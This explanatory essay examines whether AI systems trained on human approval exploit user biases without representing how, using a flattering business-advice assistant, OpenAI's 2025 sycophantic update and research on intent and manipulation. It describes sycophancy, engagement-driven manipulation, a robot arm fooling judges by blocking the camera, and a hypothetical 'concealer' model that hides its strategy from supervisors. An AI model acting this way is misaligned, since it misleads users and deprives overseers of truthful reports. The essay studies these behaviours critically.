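# Unaware AI systems and undetected harm: should a system understand how it reaches its goals?

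## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many AI systems learn from the reactions of the people who use them. A video site's recommender learns from clicks and watch time, and a chatbot learns in part from people's ratings of its answers. Such a system can do well by serving people, but also by exploiting regular errors in how they judge and choose, even if nobody planned this. Sometimes the system itself has no usable account of why its outputs succeed. Harm that arises this way may go unnoticed, which is the main reason for a proposal that developers build systems that can model how they reach their goals and report this to the people in charge.

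### The flattering assistant

Suppose a company trains an assistant on approval ratings. A user who is about to leave her job to open a café asks it for an opinion on her business plan. The assistant could tell her that the rent would leave no profit in an ordinary month, or it could praise her courage and tidy the plan's wording. She gives the second answer a higher rating, as many people would. Training then makes such answers slightly more likely for all users, and after enough rounds the assistant flatters people routinely. Its ratings rise, even though the café loses money after it opens.

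The approval rating is the objective here, the quantity that training raises. The company presumably cares whether the advice helps, but it cannot check what happens to millions of users afterwards, so it uses the rating as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for helpfulness.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT uses reinforcement learning. Engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, score these with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In RLHF, the scores come from people or from a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. The process does not record why a response scored well. The means, or the causal path by which an output raises the objective, can be good information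 or pleasant agreement, and the score does not distinguish between them.

In a simplified model, the user's rating is *r* = *u* + *b*, where *u* is what she gives for the help she thinks she got and *b* is what she gives for the pleasure of hearing that she is right. Training uses only the sum, so it favours praise whenever a little more praise adds more to *b* than it takes from *u*. Neither term includes her later losses.

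Random errors in people's ratings would largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. A bias is a systematic error, in the same direction each time, so training can teach a system to take advantage of it. Bias exploitation means raising the objective through such an error, whether or not anyone intends it. Flattery is one form. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in which a recommender that maximises engagement might steer people into a long video series that they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. The café's losses are a side effect, meaning a change in the world or in people that the objective does not measure.

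The café owner is invented, but OpenAI released an assistant much like hers in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear and, by the company's own account, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The diagnosis is the developer's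 retrospective judgement and wasn't tested with a controlled comparison. Still, it closely matches the café example, in which the numbers also looked fine.

### How well the example holds up

The flattering assistant is a fair example only if users rate flattery more highly and flattery harms them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophantic AI affects people in disputes with others. In their most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who received disapproval. Across the team's three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers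 9 to 15% higher in quality. They often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". The design had no neutral condition, so the gap between endorsement and disapproval may overstate the effect of a milder assistant.

Users' approval can also change when results do not. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. When simulated users pushed back on its answers in a benchmark test, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Neither the quality of the final emails nor the rate at which people changed their opinions differed significantly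 between versions. The study is good evidence that ratings are a weak guide to what an assistant does for its users, though it is poor evidence of harm.

People seem to know, at least partly, that they are not choosing an AI system for its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic system was the choice of 54.6%. Those who chose it were disproportionately likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

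The main evidence against the example is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its 1,500 participants were given tasks from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Each participant stated an initial leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings, which brought the choices of groups with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push choices further apart.

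The conflict with Cheng's team is smaller than it looks because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared a flattering assistant with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant with no assistant. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank, which suggests that flattery has a harmful effect but that useful information usually outweighs it. The café owner might be worse off than with a frank assistant and still better off than with none. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so training on their reactions would not increase flattery indefinitely.

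### Five premises

The argument for systems that know and report their means can be set out as follows.

1. Training on human reactions rewards whatever raises those reactions, including bias exploitation.
2. A system can come to exploit biases without representing that it does so.
3. When neither the system nor the people around it represent the means, the harm tends to go unnoticed.
4. A system that represents its means could avoid the harmful ones or disclose them.
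5. Developers can make such disclosures faithful, meaning true to the process that produced the output, and useful to supervisors.

The conclusion is that developers should build systems that model and report how they reach their goals. No single author has made the argument in this form. It combines ideas from several sources, and some of the people who contributed those ideas would reject the argument as a whole.

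The opening claim is about the pressure that training puts on a system. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. They add that a system may fail to act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little data or capacity. So the claim can be true of the training setup even if a particular assistant remains quite frank.

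An early version of the second premise comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told the New Statesman that the algorithms that select content on social media are not "particularly intelligent", but in his account they learned to alter users' minds when their designers had expected them to serve existing tastes. Whether deployed recommenders have done this is an empirical question. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) describes a simpler case, in which developers used human feedback to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball. The arm learned to place its hand so that it blocked the camera's view and appeared to have succeeded. This fooled the human judges, but it is hard to see why the arm's controller would have needed any model of them to find the trick through trial and reward.

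A user, a developer or an outside auditor could in principle catch the harm. Noshin and colleagues found in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it happens. Developers and auditors have behavioural data, but the data are ambiguous. With recommenders, for example, it is not easy to tell whether the system is learning what users like or nudging them towards what suits its objective, according to a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Still, the word "tends" in the third premise matters, because some harm is noticed. OpenAI saw the problem with its flattering update within a few days, without any report from the model about the means it was using. Crude flattery is fairly easy to spot once many people meet it. The argument is stronger for subtler effects, which are by their nature harder to document.

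The last two premises concern the remedy and have their own history in work on informed oversight, the problem of giving supervisors enough information to judge what a system has done. Both could be false even if the diagnosis is right. An assistant might represent that its praise works and keep praising, since representing a means gives it no reason to avoid it. Or it might give a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires judging that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the danger of building a system that explicitly understands human weaknesses.

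"Aware" is a functional term here and implies nothing about whether a system has experiences. A system is aware of its means if it represents them in a form that it can reason about or report. An unaware system succeeds by some means without representing them in this way. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" similarly, for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They make no claim about the system's moral status and leave responsibility for safety with the designers. The flattering assistant may well contain statistics about which phrases please which users, but it is aware in this sense only if it can also use the fact that a given answer is succeeding by flattery.

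### Unintended and intended corruption of values

The argument's background includes a distinction that the computer engineer Wei Dai drew in 2018, when he described two problems he thought AI safety researchers had neglected. He started from the observation that machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that happen to trigger a wrong response and that a search can find, and also fail when conditions no longer resemble those of their training. Dai saw no reason to expect the human faculties that produce value judgements to do any better.

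Dai's first problem is how to stop AI systems from unintentionally corrupting human values, even when the systems are on their users' side. AI systems could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. They could offer options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of video games and social media. A system that tries to learn what people most want might in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. And someone who sincerely asks for help with a philosophical question could receive a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, but he thought AI would probably make it much worse, because new technology would arrive faster than people learned to handle it safely.

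The other problem is defending people's values against deliberate corruption. In a world with many AI systems and many owners, owners would have a strong incentive to use their systems to shift other people's values to their own advantage. The attacker's goal is easy to measure, since he can check whether the target now accepts the value or behaves more profitably. The defender's goal is harder to measure, because it is unclear how to separate manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would severely hinder a person's own moral development. Dai also thought that people with complex values and doubts about them would be at a disadvantage when competing against systems with simple goals.

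One reader objected at the time that the analogy is weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and should often be able to detect when a quick reaction has misled them. Dai replied that this check may work much of the time against other humans but probably not against much stronger optimisation, and that intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction. Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the flattering assistant, because the café owner wanted a business that covers its costs, and the advice was bad by her own standard.

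*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) similarly distinguishes "strategic" harm, where optimisation intentionally changes the world, from "agnostic" harm, an unintended drift of the kind that chaotic systems produce. The assistant doesn't fit neatly into either this scheme or Dai's. Nobody intends its flattery, but the flattery isn't drift, because training selects for it and would probably produce it again if the company started over. The lack of intent matches Dai's unintended corruption, but the flattery has the easily measured target that he attributed to the attacker.

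Under the proposed remedy, an assistant would know which of its answers worked by flattery. A well-meaning assistant could drop those answers or warn the user, but someone who wants to shift other people's values could use the same knowledge to manipulate them. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong have argued that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know human irrationalities than to know human values.

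## What it means for a system to be unaware of its own strategy

Different internal processes can produce the same flattering answer. In each of the five versions below, the assistant praises the café owner's plan and earns a high rating. The versions differ in what the assistant represents about why the praise works and in whether it can report this.

- The reflex: Training made certain flattering phrases more likely because they had earned high ratings. Nothing in the system represents what the phrases do to a reader.
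- The predictor: The system drafts several answers, estimates the rating this user would give each, and sends the one with the highest estimate. It has learned that hesitant writers give high ratings to warm answers, just as it has learned that programmers give them to short ones. It doesn't separate ratings earned by pleasing people from ratings earned by informing them.
- The silent planner: The system represents the fact that praise pleases this user and that pleased users give higher ratings, and it chooses its answers accordingly. When someone asks why it praised the plan, it cannot draw on this fact to reply.
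- The open planner: The system plans in the same way and tells anyone who asks.
- The concealer: The system plans in the same way and could say so, but it gives its supervisors a different explanation.

"Unaware" describes the reflex and the predictor, but not the silent planner. The silent planner can reason with the fact that flattery works, which is enough for awareness in the functional sense, although a supervisor who relies on its explanations is no better informed than with the reflex. The predictor is a closer call, because it represents how ratings vary with the kind of user and the kind of answer. But it doesn't represent how an answer leads to a rating, which a report of its means would have to describe.

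### Three definitions of intent

Formal definitions of intent can help test these distinctions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from an agent's epistemic state, which consists of probabilities over the ways the world might work and a utility function over outcomes. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

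To make this precise, they hold some variables *O* at the values that the chosen action *a* would give them, and compare *a* with an alternative *a′*. The agent intends to affect *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* held at its value under *a*)

for some alternative, where EU is expected utility, and if no smaller set of variables would do. An agent with several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, intends the whole set. To intend a particular value of *O*, the agent must also consider that value possible and consider no other possible value better.

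Suppose a frank answer would score three points for perceived help and none for pleasure, while a flattering one would score two for each. The assistant flatters because four points is more than three. If the user were certain to add the two points for pleasure whatever the assistant wrote, the frank answer would score five and the flattering one still four, so the assistant would no longer have a reason to flatter. It therefore intended the pleasure. Guaranteeing the café's losses would not change the assistant's choice, so it did not intend them.

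This calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, so it distinguishes among the five versions. The silent planner, the open planner and the concealer all intend the pleasure. The predictor intends the high rating but not the pleasure, because its model doesn't include pleasure. The reflex has no beliefs, so an observer who finds intent in it has attributed beliefs to it that it lacks.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the answer depends on which variables the model contains. In their example, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable stands for both, he intends the death. Similarly, an investigator who merged "pleased" and "gives a high rating" into one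 variable could not distinguish the predictor from the silent planner. Presumably, the best guide to choosing the variables is what the system itself represents separately.

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) draws on criminal law to reach a similar definition. It sets four conditions for directly intending a result: the agent had alternatives, it can observe or infer the result, it estimated that its action could cause the result, and it aimed at the result. All three planners meet these conditions for the user's pleasure. The predictor meets them only for the rating. The reflex lacks foresight, and so may many systems trained by model-free reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen. Ashton adds that such methods still plan implicitly, because expected reward carries information about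 how desirable future states are. That leaves some room for argument about the reflex, but an expected reward is a single number and doesn't distinguish a pleased user from an informed one.

Ashton's definition differs more sharply on the café's losses. He allows an aim to be implicit, which requires only that the agent had an alternative it foresaw as less likely to produce the result. Read literally, this definition implies that a planner that foresees the losses and flatters anyway intends them. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting what courts do, since someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm. The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers foreseen side effects. The standard example is a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Ashton showed how to add this category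 to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021).

Recklessness and negligence rank below oblique intent. In English law, recklessness now requires awareness of the risk, while negligence does not. If courts applied these categories to algorithms, an unaware assistant could be negligent at most. Its owner might be in a worse position, because courts have sometimes treated deliberate ignorance of a fact as knowledge of it.

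In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent and fix a fault in it. In their example, a recommender earns a reward whenever the user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best outcome for the recommender because it guarantees watch time. Under the older definition, the recommender therefore intends watching only when the user falls asleep, which it cannot influence. Ward and colleagues instead tie intent to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and they prove that an agent can intend only what its action causes in its own model of the world.

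Their definition classifies the five versions the same way when applied to an assistant's own model. It also distinguishes the concealer, whose misleading explanation is a further action with its own purpose. An honest explanation would serve the concealer just as well if its supervisors were certain to remain ignorant whatever it told them, so it intends their ignorance as well as the user's pleasure.

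The recommender example also shows that a system's intent may reveal little about its means. The recommender intends for the user to watch, whether it matches their taste for comedy or drama or serves addictive content, and both methods can work equally well. Only a model with another variable, such as craving, could distinguish the two methods.

### Reading intent from behaviour

Nobody can directly look up what a large network believes. Ashton is fairly optimistic, because investigators can inspect an algorithm in a way that they cannot inspect a defendant's mind. Carroll and colleagues are more cautious, noting that language models and model-free agents often have only implicit models of the world, which makes definitions based on belief hard to apply.

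Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, behavioural definition. An experimenter fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one if the system responds optimally to every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the idea with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin. One agent had practised only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had practised with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana".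 It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

Another of their demonstrations shows that behaviour alone can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that she already knew how to make it. Since the model changed its behaviour once the outcome was guaranteed, a naive use of the test implies that it had intended to teach her. Ward and colleagues see two better explanations. The model may not have connected the text with an explosive until the user named it, in which case it taught her unintentionally. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of the explosive led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The two replies are consistent with either explanation. These are also individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this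 way.

### Selection that passes for planning

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adjust to a wider pipe. But a mouse looking for cheese on an icy floor would qualify if it ran the other way after learning that the cheese was now usually on the left.

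Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

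This explains how the reflex can look like a planner. A planner compares possible answers now and picks one for its expected effect. Training made a similar comparison earlier, on real people, and kept whatever they rewarded. The remaining phrases fit the users' weakness as closely as if they had been chosen on purpose, but the system need not contain any trace of the comparison. An observer who sees only the finished assistant, talking to the kind of people it was trained on, cannot tell whether it is planning or repeating what was rewarded.

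The difference appears when the world changes after training. If users came to despise praise, the reflex would keep praising them until the company retrained it. The predictor would adjust only if the change showed up in features it had learned to use. A planner could adjust as soon as it received information about the change. Even a network with fixed weights can do this, because information in the prompt can change its behaviour, and Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts fairly robustly in this way. But only a change that training did not cover can show the difference, since a reflex trained on both vain and modest users can behave differently towards each without planning.

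| Version | Intends the high rating | Intends the user's pleasure | Adapts to a new situation without retraining | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | No | No | No | Yes |
| Predictor | Yes | No | Only through familiar features | Yes |
| Silent planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concealer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The columns on intent hold for all three definitions when they are applied to the system's own model. None of the definitions depends on the system's ability to report, so establishing intent does not tell us whether the system could disclose its means.

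Natural selection is a useful test case because it produces cunning strategies that nobody devised. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that males try to mate with the flowers and carry away their pollen. The orchid exploits an error in the wasp's perception, yet a single plant acts as reflexively as the assistant that repeats flattering phrases. If male wasps' preferences changed, the flowers might change to match over many generations, so under a literal reading of Kenton and colleagues' definition, the lineage and selection together adapt like an agent. But selection works only through pollination that has already happened and contains no forecast of what a wasp will do. Adaptation is therefore evidence of influence directed at a goal, but it doesn't establish that anything represents how the goal is reached.

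An A/B test is a similar example that takes only hours. A news site has a story about a drug that harmed mice. It shows half its readers a sober headline and the other half one implying that the drug kills people, and its software keeps whichever gets more clicks. The software would have kept the sober headline if it had got more clicks, so it passes the adaptation test while the experiment is running. It can be said to intend clicks, but it stores only a click count for each headline. It has no variable for what readers believe, so it cannot intend to mislead them.

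More strangely, the behavioural test suggests that the software may have intended its readers' false belief. If every reader already believed that the drug was deadly, whichever headline they saw, the misleading headline might lose its advantage. The software would then switch headlines, and the test treats such a switch as evidence of intent. The software needs no theory of its readers to do this because it tests the headlines on them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and that it suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

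If an editor wrote the misleading headline to frighten people, the intent is hers. But if she only asked a language model for twenty lively variants, perhaps nobody involved represented how the winning headline succeeded.

### What a system can know besides its means

Awareness of means is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is a model and whether it is in training or in use. The reflex might accurately describe itself as a language model and give the date of its last training run without knowing why its answers earn high ratings. The silent planner might know that praise pleases this user without representing anything about itself. The concealer probably needs both kinds of knowledge, since it has to tell supervisors from users and foresee what they would do with an honest answer.

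Knowledge of human psychology is also distinct from awareness of one's own strategy. A model that learned from textbooks may explain very well why flattery works and still flatter the café owner without planning to, because it doesn't use that knowledge when it answers her. A model that plans its flattery needs little psychology beyond the fact that praise pleases her.

Awareness of one's means is also separate from consciousness. A waiter is conscious, but he may never notice that he earns larger tips when he compliments diners on their choices. A simple program with a table of probabilities and utilities could satisfy Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition whether or not it felt anything.

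The open planner might report that its answer would please the user because it had read the answer back and recognised flattery, as any other reader could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this should not count as introspection. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had proposed a looser definition, requiring only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. Song and colleagues object that, under this definition, a person would be introspecting if she learned of her fever by reading a thermometer that someone else had used on her while she slept. They require a process that reveals internal states more reliably than any method open to an outsider that takes no more computation. The four models they tested did not meet this standard when judging one of their own settings.

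An inferred report can still be true and useful. But if a second model could produce it from the transcript, supervisors gain little by asking the assistant itself.

### Is awareness only a manner of speaking?

Because the five versions sometimes behave differently, a sceptic can't settle the matter by saying that networks contain numbers and that words like "plans" and "knows" merely help people talk about them. Ward and colleagues note that Shanahan has warned against using such words for language models.

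Suppose the company tells the assistant in the prompt, for the first time, that an accountant who dislikes compliments will rate its answers. The reflex keeps complimenting, and so does the predictor unless it learned in training how accountants rate. The three planners stop, though they may look for something else that pleases accountants. Suppose the company then forbids praise but lets ordinary users do the rating. A planner can find another way to please the café owner, such as agreeing that her landlord is unreasonable, while a reflex can only use substitutes that training happened to reward.

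The planners differ in what they report. The open planner can correctly predict when it will flatter. The silent planner's explanations don't match its behaviour, whoever asks. The concealer's explanations probably depend on the audience and on what it would lose by answering honestly. A single conversation may not be enough to distinguish the silent planner from the concealer, because both give the wrong reason. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to vary who seems to be asking and what they could do with the answer, but a capable concealer might recognise the test.

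The sceptic is partly right. A predictor that learned from more kinds of people would behave like a planner in more situations, so the boundary between the two is gradual. Kenton and colleagues also accept that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Evidence from inside the network could narrow the disagreement. If researchers found an internal state that tracked how pleased the user would be, and suppressing it stopped the flattery, it would be hard to argue that the system was only repeating phrases that had worked before.

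## Whether influence without intent counts as manipulation

If the assistant's flattery is only a reflex, the assistant intends nothing by it. Most philosophers who write about manipulation think that a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something. On their view, the assistant isn't manipulating the café owner, however well its flattery works. Either unaware systems don't manipulate people, or the definition needs to change. The choice has legal consequences, because EU law prohibits certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques.

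*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, describes a test case in which an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of every political leaning extreme-right videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer expected the algorithm to find things that people already cared about and did not foresee this. We can also assume that the algorithm is unaware, so that it predicts viewing time without representing anyone's fear or fascination.

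### Accounts that require a state of mind

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The engineer did not intend to exploit anyone. By the formal definitions of intent, the recommender intends the viewing time but not the exploitation of fear, which it doesn't represent. So by this definition nobody has manipulated the viewers, though a propagandist who picked the same videos to exploit their fear would have.

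Requiring manipulation to be covert leaves open what must be hidden. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk considers three possibilities, which are the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, and the way the message came about. On the last reading, any unlabelled AI-generated message would count as manipulation. Klenk also thinks that manipulation can happen in the open, as when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even if buyers know why. He adds that defining manipulation as hidden shifts some of the burden onto victims, who are then expected to get better at spotting it.

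Marcia Baron's account is less demanding. As Carroll and colleagues report it, a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, and need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. The company's aim is viewing time. But if recklessness requires awareness of a risk, as it does in English law, the engineer isn't reckless while she has no idea what her algorithm is doing. She becomes reckless if a colleague shows her the videos and she leaves the algorithm running. This seems a sensible way to assign blame, but the viewers' experience is the same before and after she finds out.

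The philosopher Noggle holds that manipulation requires an intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Klenk's counterexample is a website owner whose A/B testing software automatically installs the winning design. That design may mislead customers, even though the owner wanted only sales and never tried to trick anyone.

### Accounts based on function

Klenk's own proposal, the indifference view, defines manipulation as influence that is directed at a goal but whose means are not chosen in order to show people reasons. The goal can be a system's function, so nobody has to intend it. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk applies this to YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which works to keep people watching. It selects videos, including extremist ones, without regard to whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. By this standard, the Instagram recommender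 unwittingly manipulates its viewers, and the website's owner unwittingly manipulates customers.

On the indifference view, influence can be manipulative even when its content is good. Klenk discusses an example from the philosopher Gorin, in which a politician uses sound arguments only because she thinks they will win votes. Klenk regards her as manipulative because she would use something else if it worked better. By the same reasoning, a recommender that offers excellent documentaries only because they hold attention is manipulative, and so is an explanation chosen only because it reassures people. The view therefore covers much more than the exploitation of biases.

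Pepp and colleagues give a narrower account. They start from the idea that influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it. Their counterexample is Daniel, three months sober, who suddenly wants to get drunk when he sees a stranger resembling the former partner he used to drink with. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning but has hardly manipulated him. They therefore add that the behaviour must exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's looks don't exist because of their effect on Daniel, but the recommender shows propaganda partly because it makes people watch more than they would rationally have chosen.

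The added condition fits trained systems, because training keeps behaviour for its past effects on people. It also means that the documentary recommender does not count as manipulative, provided that people have good reasons to watch what it offers. The notion of bypassing reason is weaker. Klenk observes that people accept much of what trusted sources tell them without conscious deliberation, and nobody calls this manipulation. Pepp and colleagues therefore need some way to tell a reasonable shortcut from an error. Bias exploitation has the same difficulty, because calling a viewer's habit a systematic error requires some view of what she would otherwise have chosen.

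### Does the indifference view make all generated text manipulative?

Klenk acknowledges that his account risks classifying generative AI as "necessarily manipulative". A model trained only to predict text might not count, since it has no obvious function of influencing its readers. A chatbot trained on approval ratings is a harder case. Suppose it correctly tells a traveller that the last train leaves at eleven. If training favoured such answers only because people liked them, the answer isn't explained by an aim of showing reasons to her, and the account would count it as manipulative. A definition that puts accurate train times in the same category as flattery is of little use to a regulator or a designer.

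Klenk's suggested test for detecting indifference is one way to narrow it. An investigator asks what the system would have produced for this user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and compares that with its actual output. With that aim, the system would have given the traveller the same answer but would have told the café owner about the rent.

The test gives sensible results in both cases, but it conflicts with Klenk's verdict on the politician. She would presumably use the same arguments if she cared about the truth, so the test would not count her as a manipulator. If the test is only a source of evidence, as Klenk presents it, her case is no problem, but the train answer may still be manipulative in principle. Treating the test as the definition means accepting that the politician is not a manipulator, which seems the better option because the voters she persuades have been given good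 reasons. Her indifference still matters as a sign of what she might do next. A recommender that is indifferent to reasons will likewise drop the documentaries once something else holds attention better.

The objection also assumes that only approval shapes the chatbot. If developers also score answers for accuracy and reject versions that do badly, concern for reasons partly explains what the model writes, and a model can be more or less indifferent to reasons. OpenAI's flattering update would count as more indifferent than its predecessor if the company's diagnosis was right. Outsiders would find this hard to establish because they rarely know what went into the training.

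### Judging by results

It may seem simpler to ask whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse under better conditions, however the influence came about. Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical version for recommenders, which doesn't require knowing what the recommender represents. Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommender take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed.

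If results alone decided the matter, however, the stranger who set off Daniel's craving would count as a manipulator. The influence may also produce people's later approval of it. Klenk imagines a system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation until they regard covert influence as legitimate. The participants who described Cheng's flattering model as "objective" show a milder form of the same problem. Asking people beforehand what they want avoids some of this problem, but Carroll and colleagues note that their answers may conflict with the platform's interests.

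### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They describe four axes along which definitions differ, and they find difficulties with each.

The first axis is whether training rewards the influence. Such an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may fail to act on it, and a network with random weights could, by extraordinary luck, be highly manipulative. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so changing them could prevent harm even if the definition of manipulation leaves them out.

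It is hard to define manipulation either with or without intent. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. A system may also use different concepts from people, so that its planning wouldn't look like planning to influence anyone's mind even if it had that effect. A definition without intent could cover a system that tries out actions during training and once happens on a covert, harmful one that is rewarded, which looks more like an accident. The unaware recommender doesn't plan to affect anyone's mind, but its behaviour is too regular to be an accident. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent partly to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, and evidence of reliability might be enough for that purpose.

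They come closest to accepting covertness as a requirement. In their view, people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, while people who know and don't agree are being coerced. Franklin and colleagues, like Klenk, disagree and point to guilt trips, which can work on people who recognise them. Even if covertness is necessary, it is unclear what a person must be unaware of: how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Asking people whether they are aware isn't a reliable check, because they may be wrong about the system and the question may prompt them to say yes.

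Harm is the most contested of the four. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by going around their judgement. Measuring harm also requires a baseline, and the recommender's effects will look different depending on whether they are compared with those of random videos, videos in order of posting, a rival's recommender, or no platform. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but Carroll and colleagues reply that a system choosing mathematics exercises would be useless if it had no influence on what students believe.

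### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if this leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

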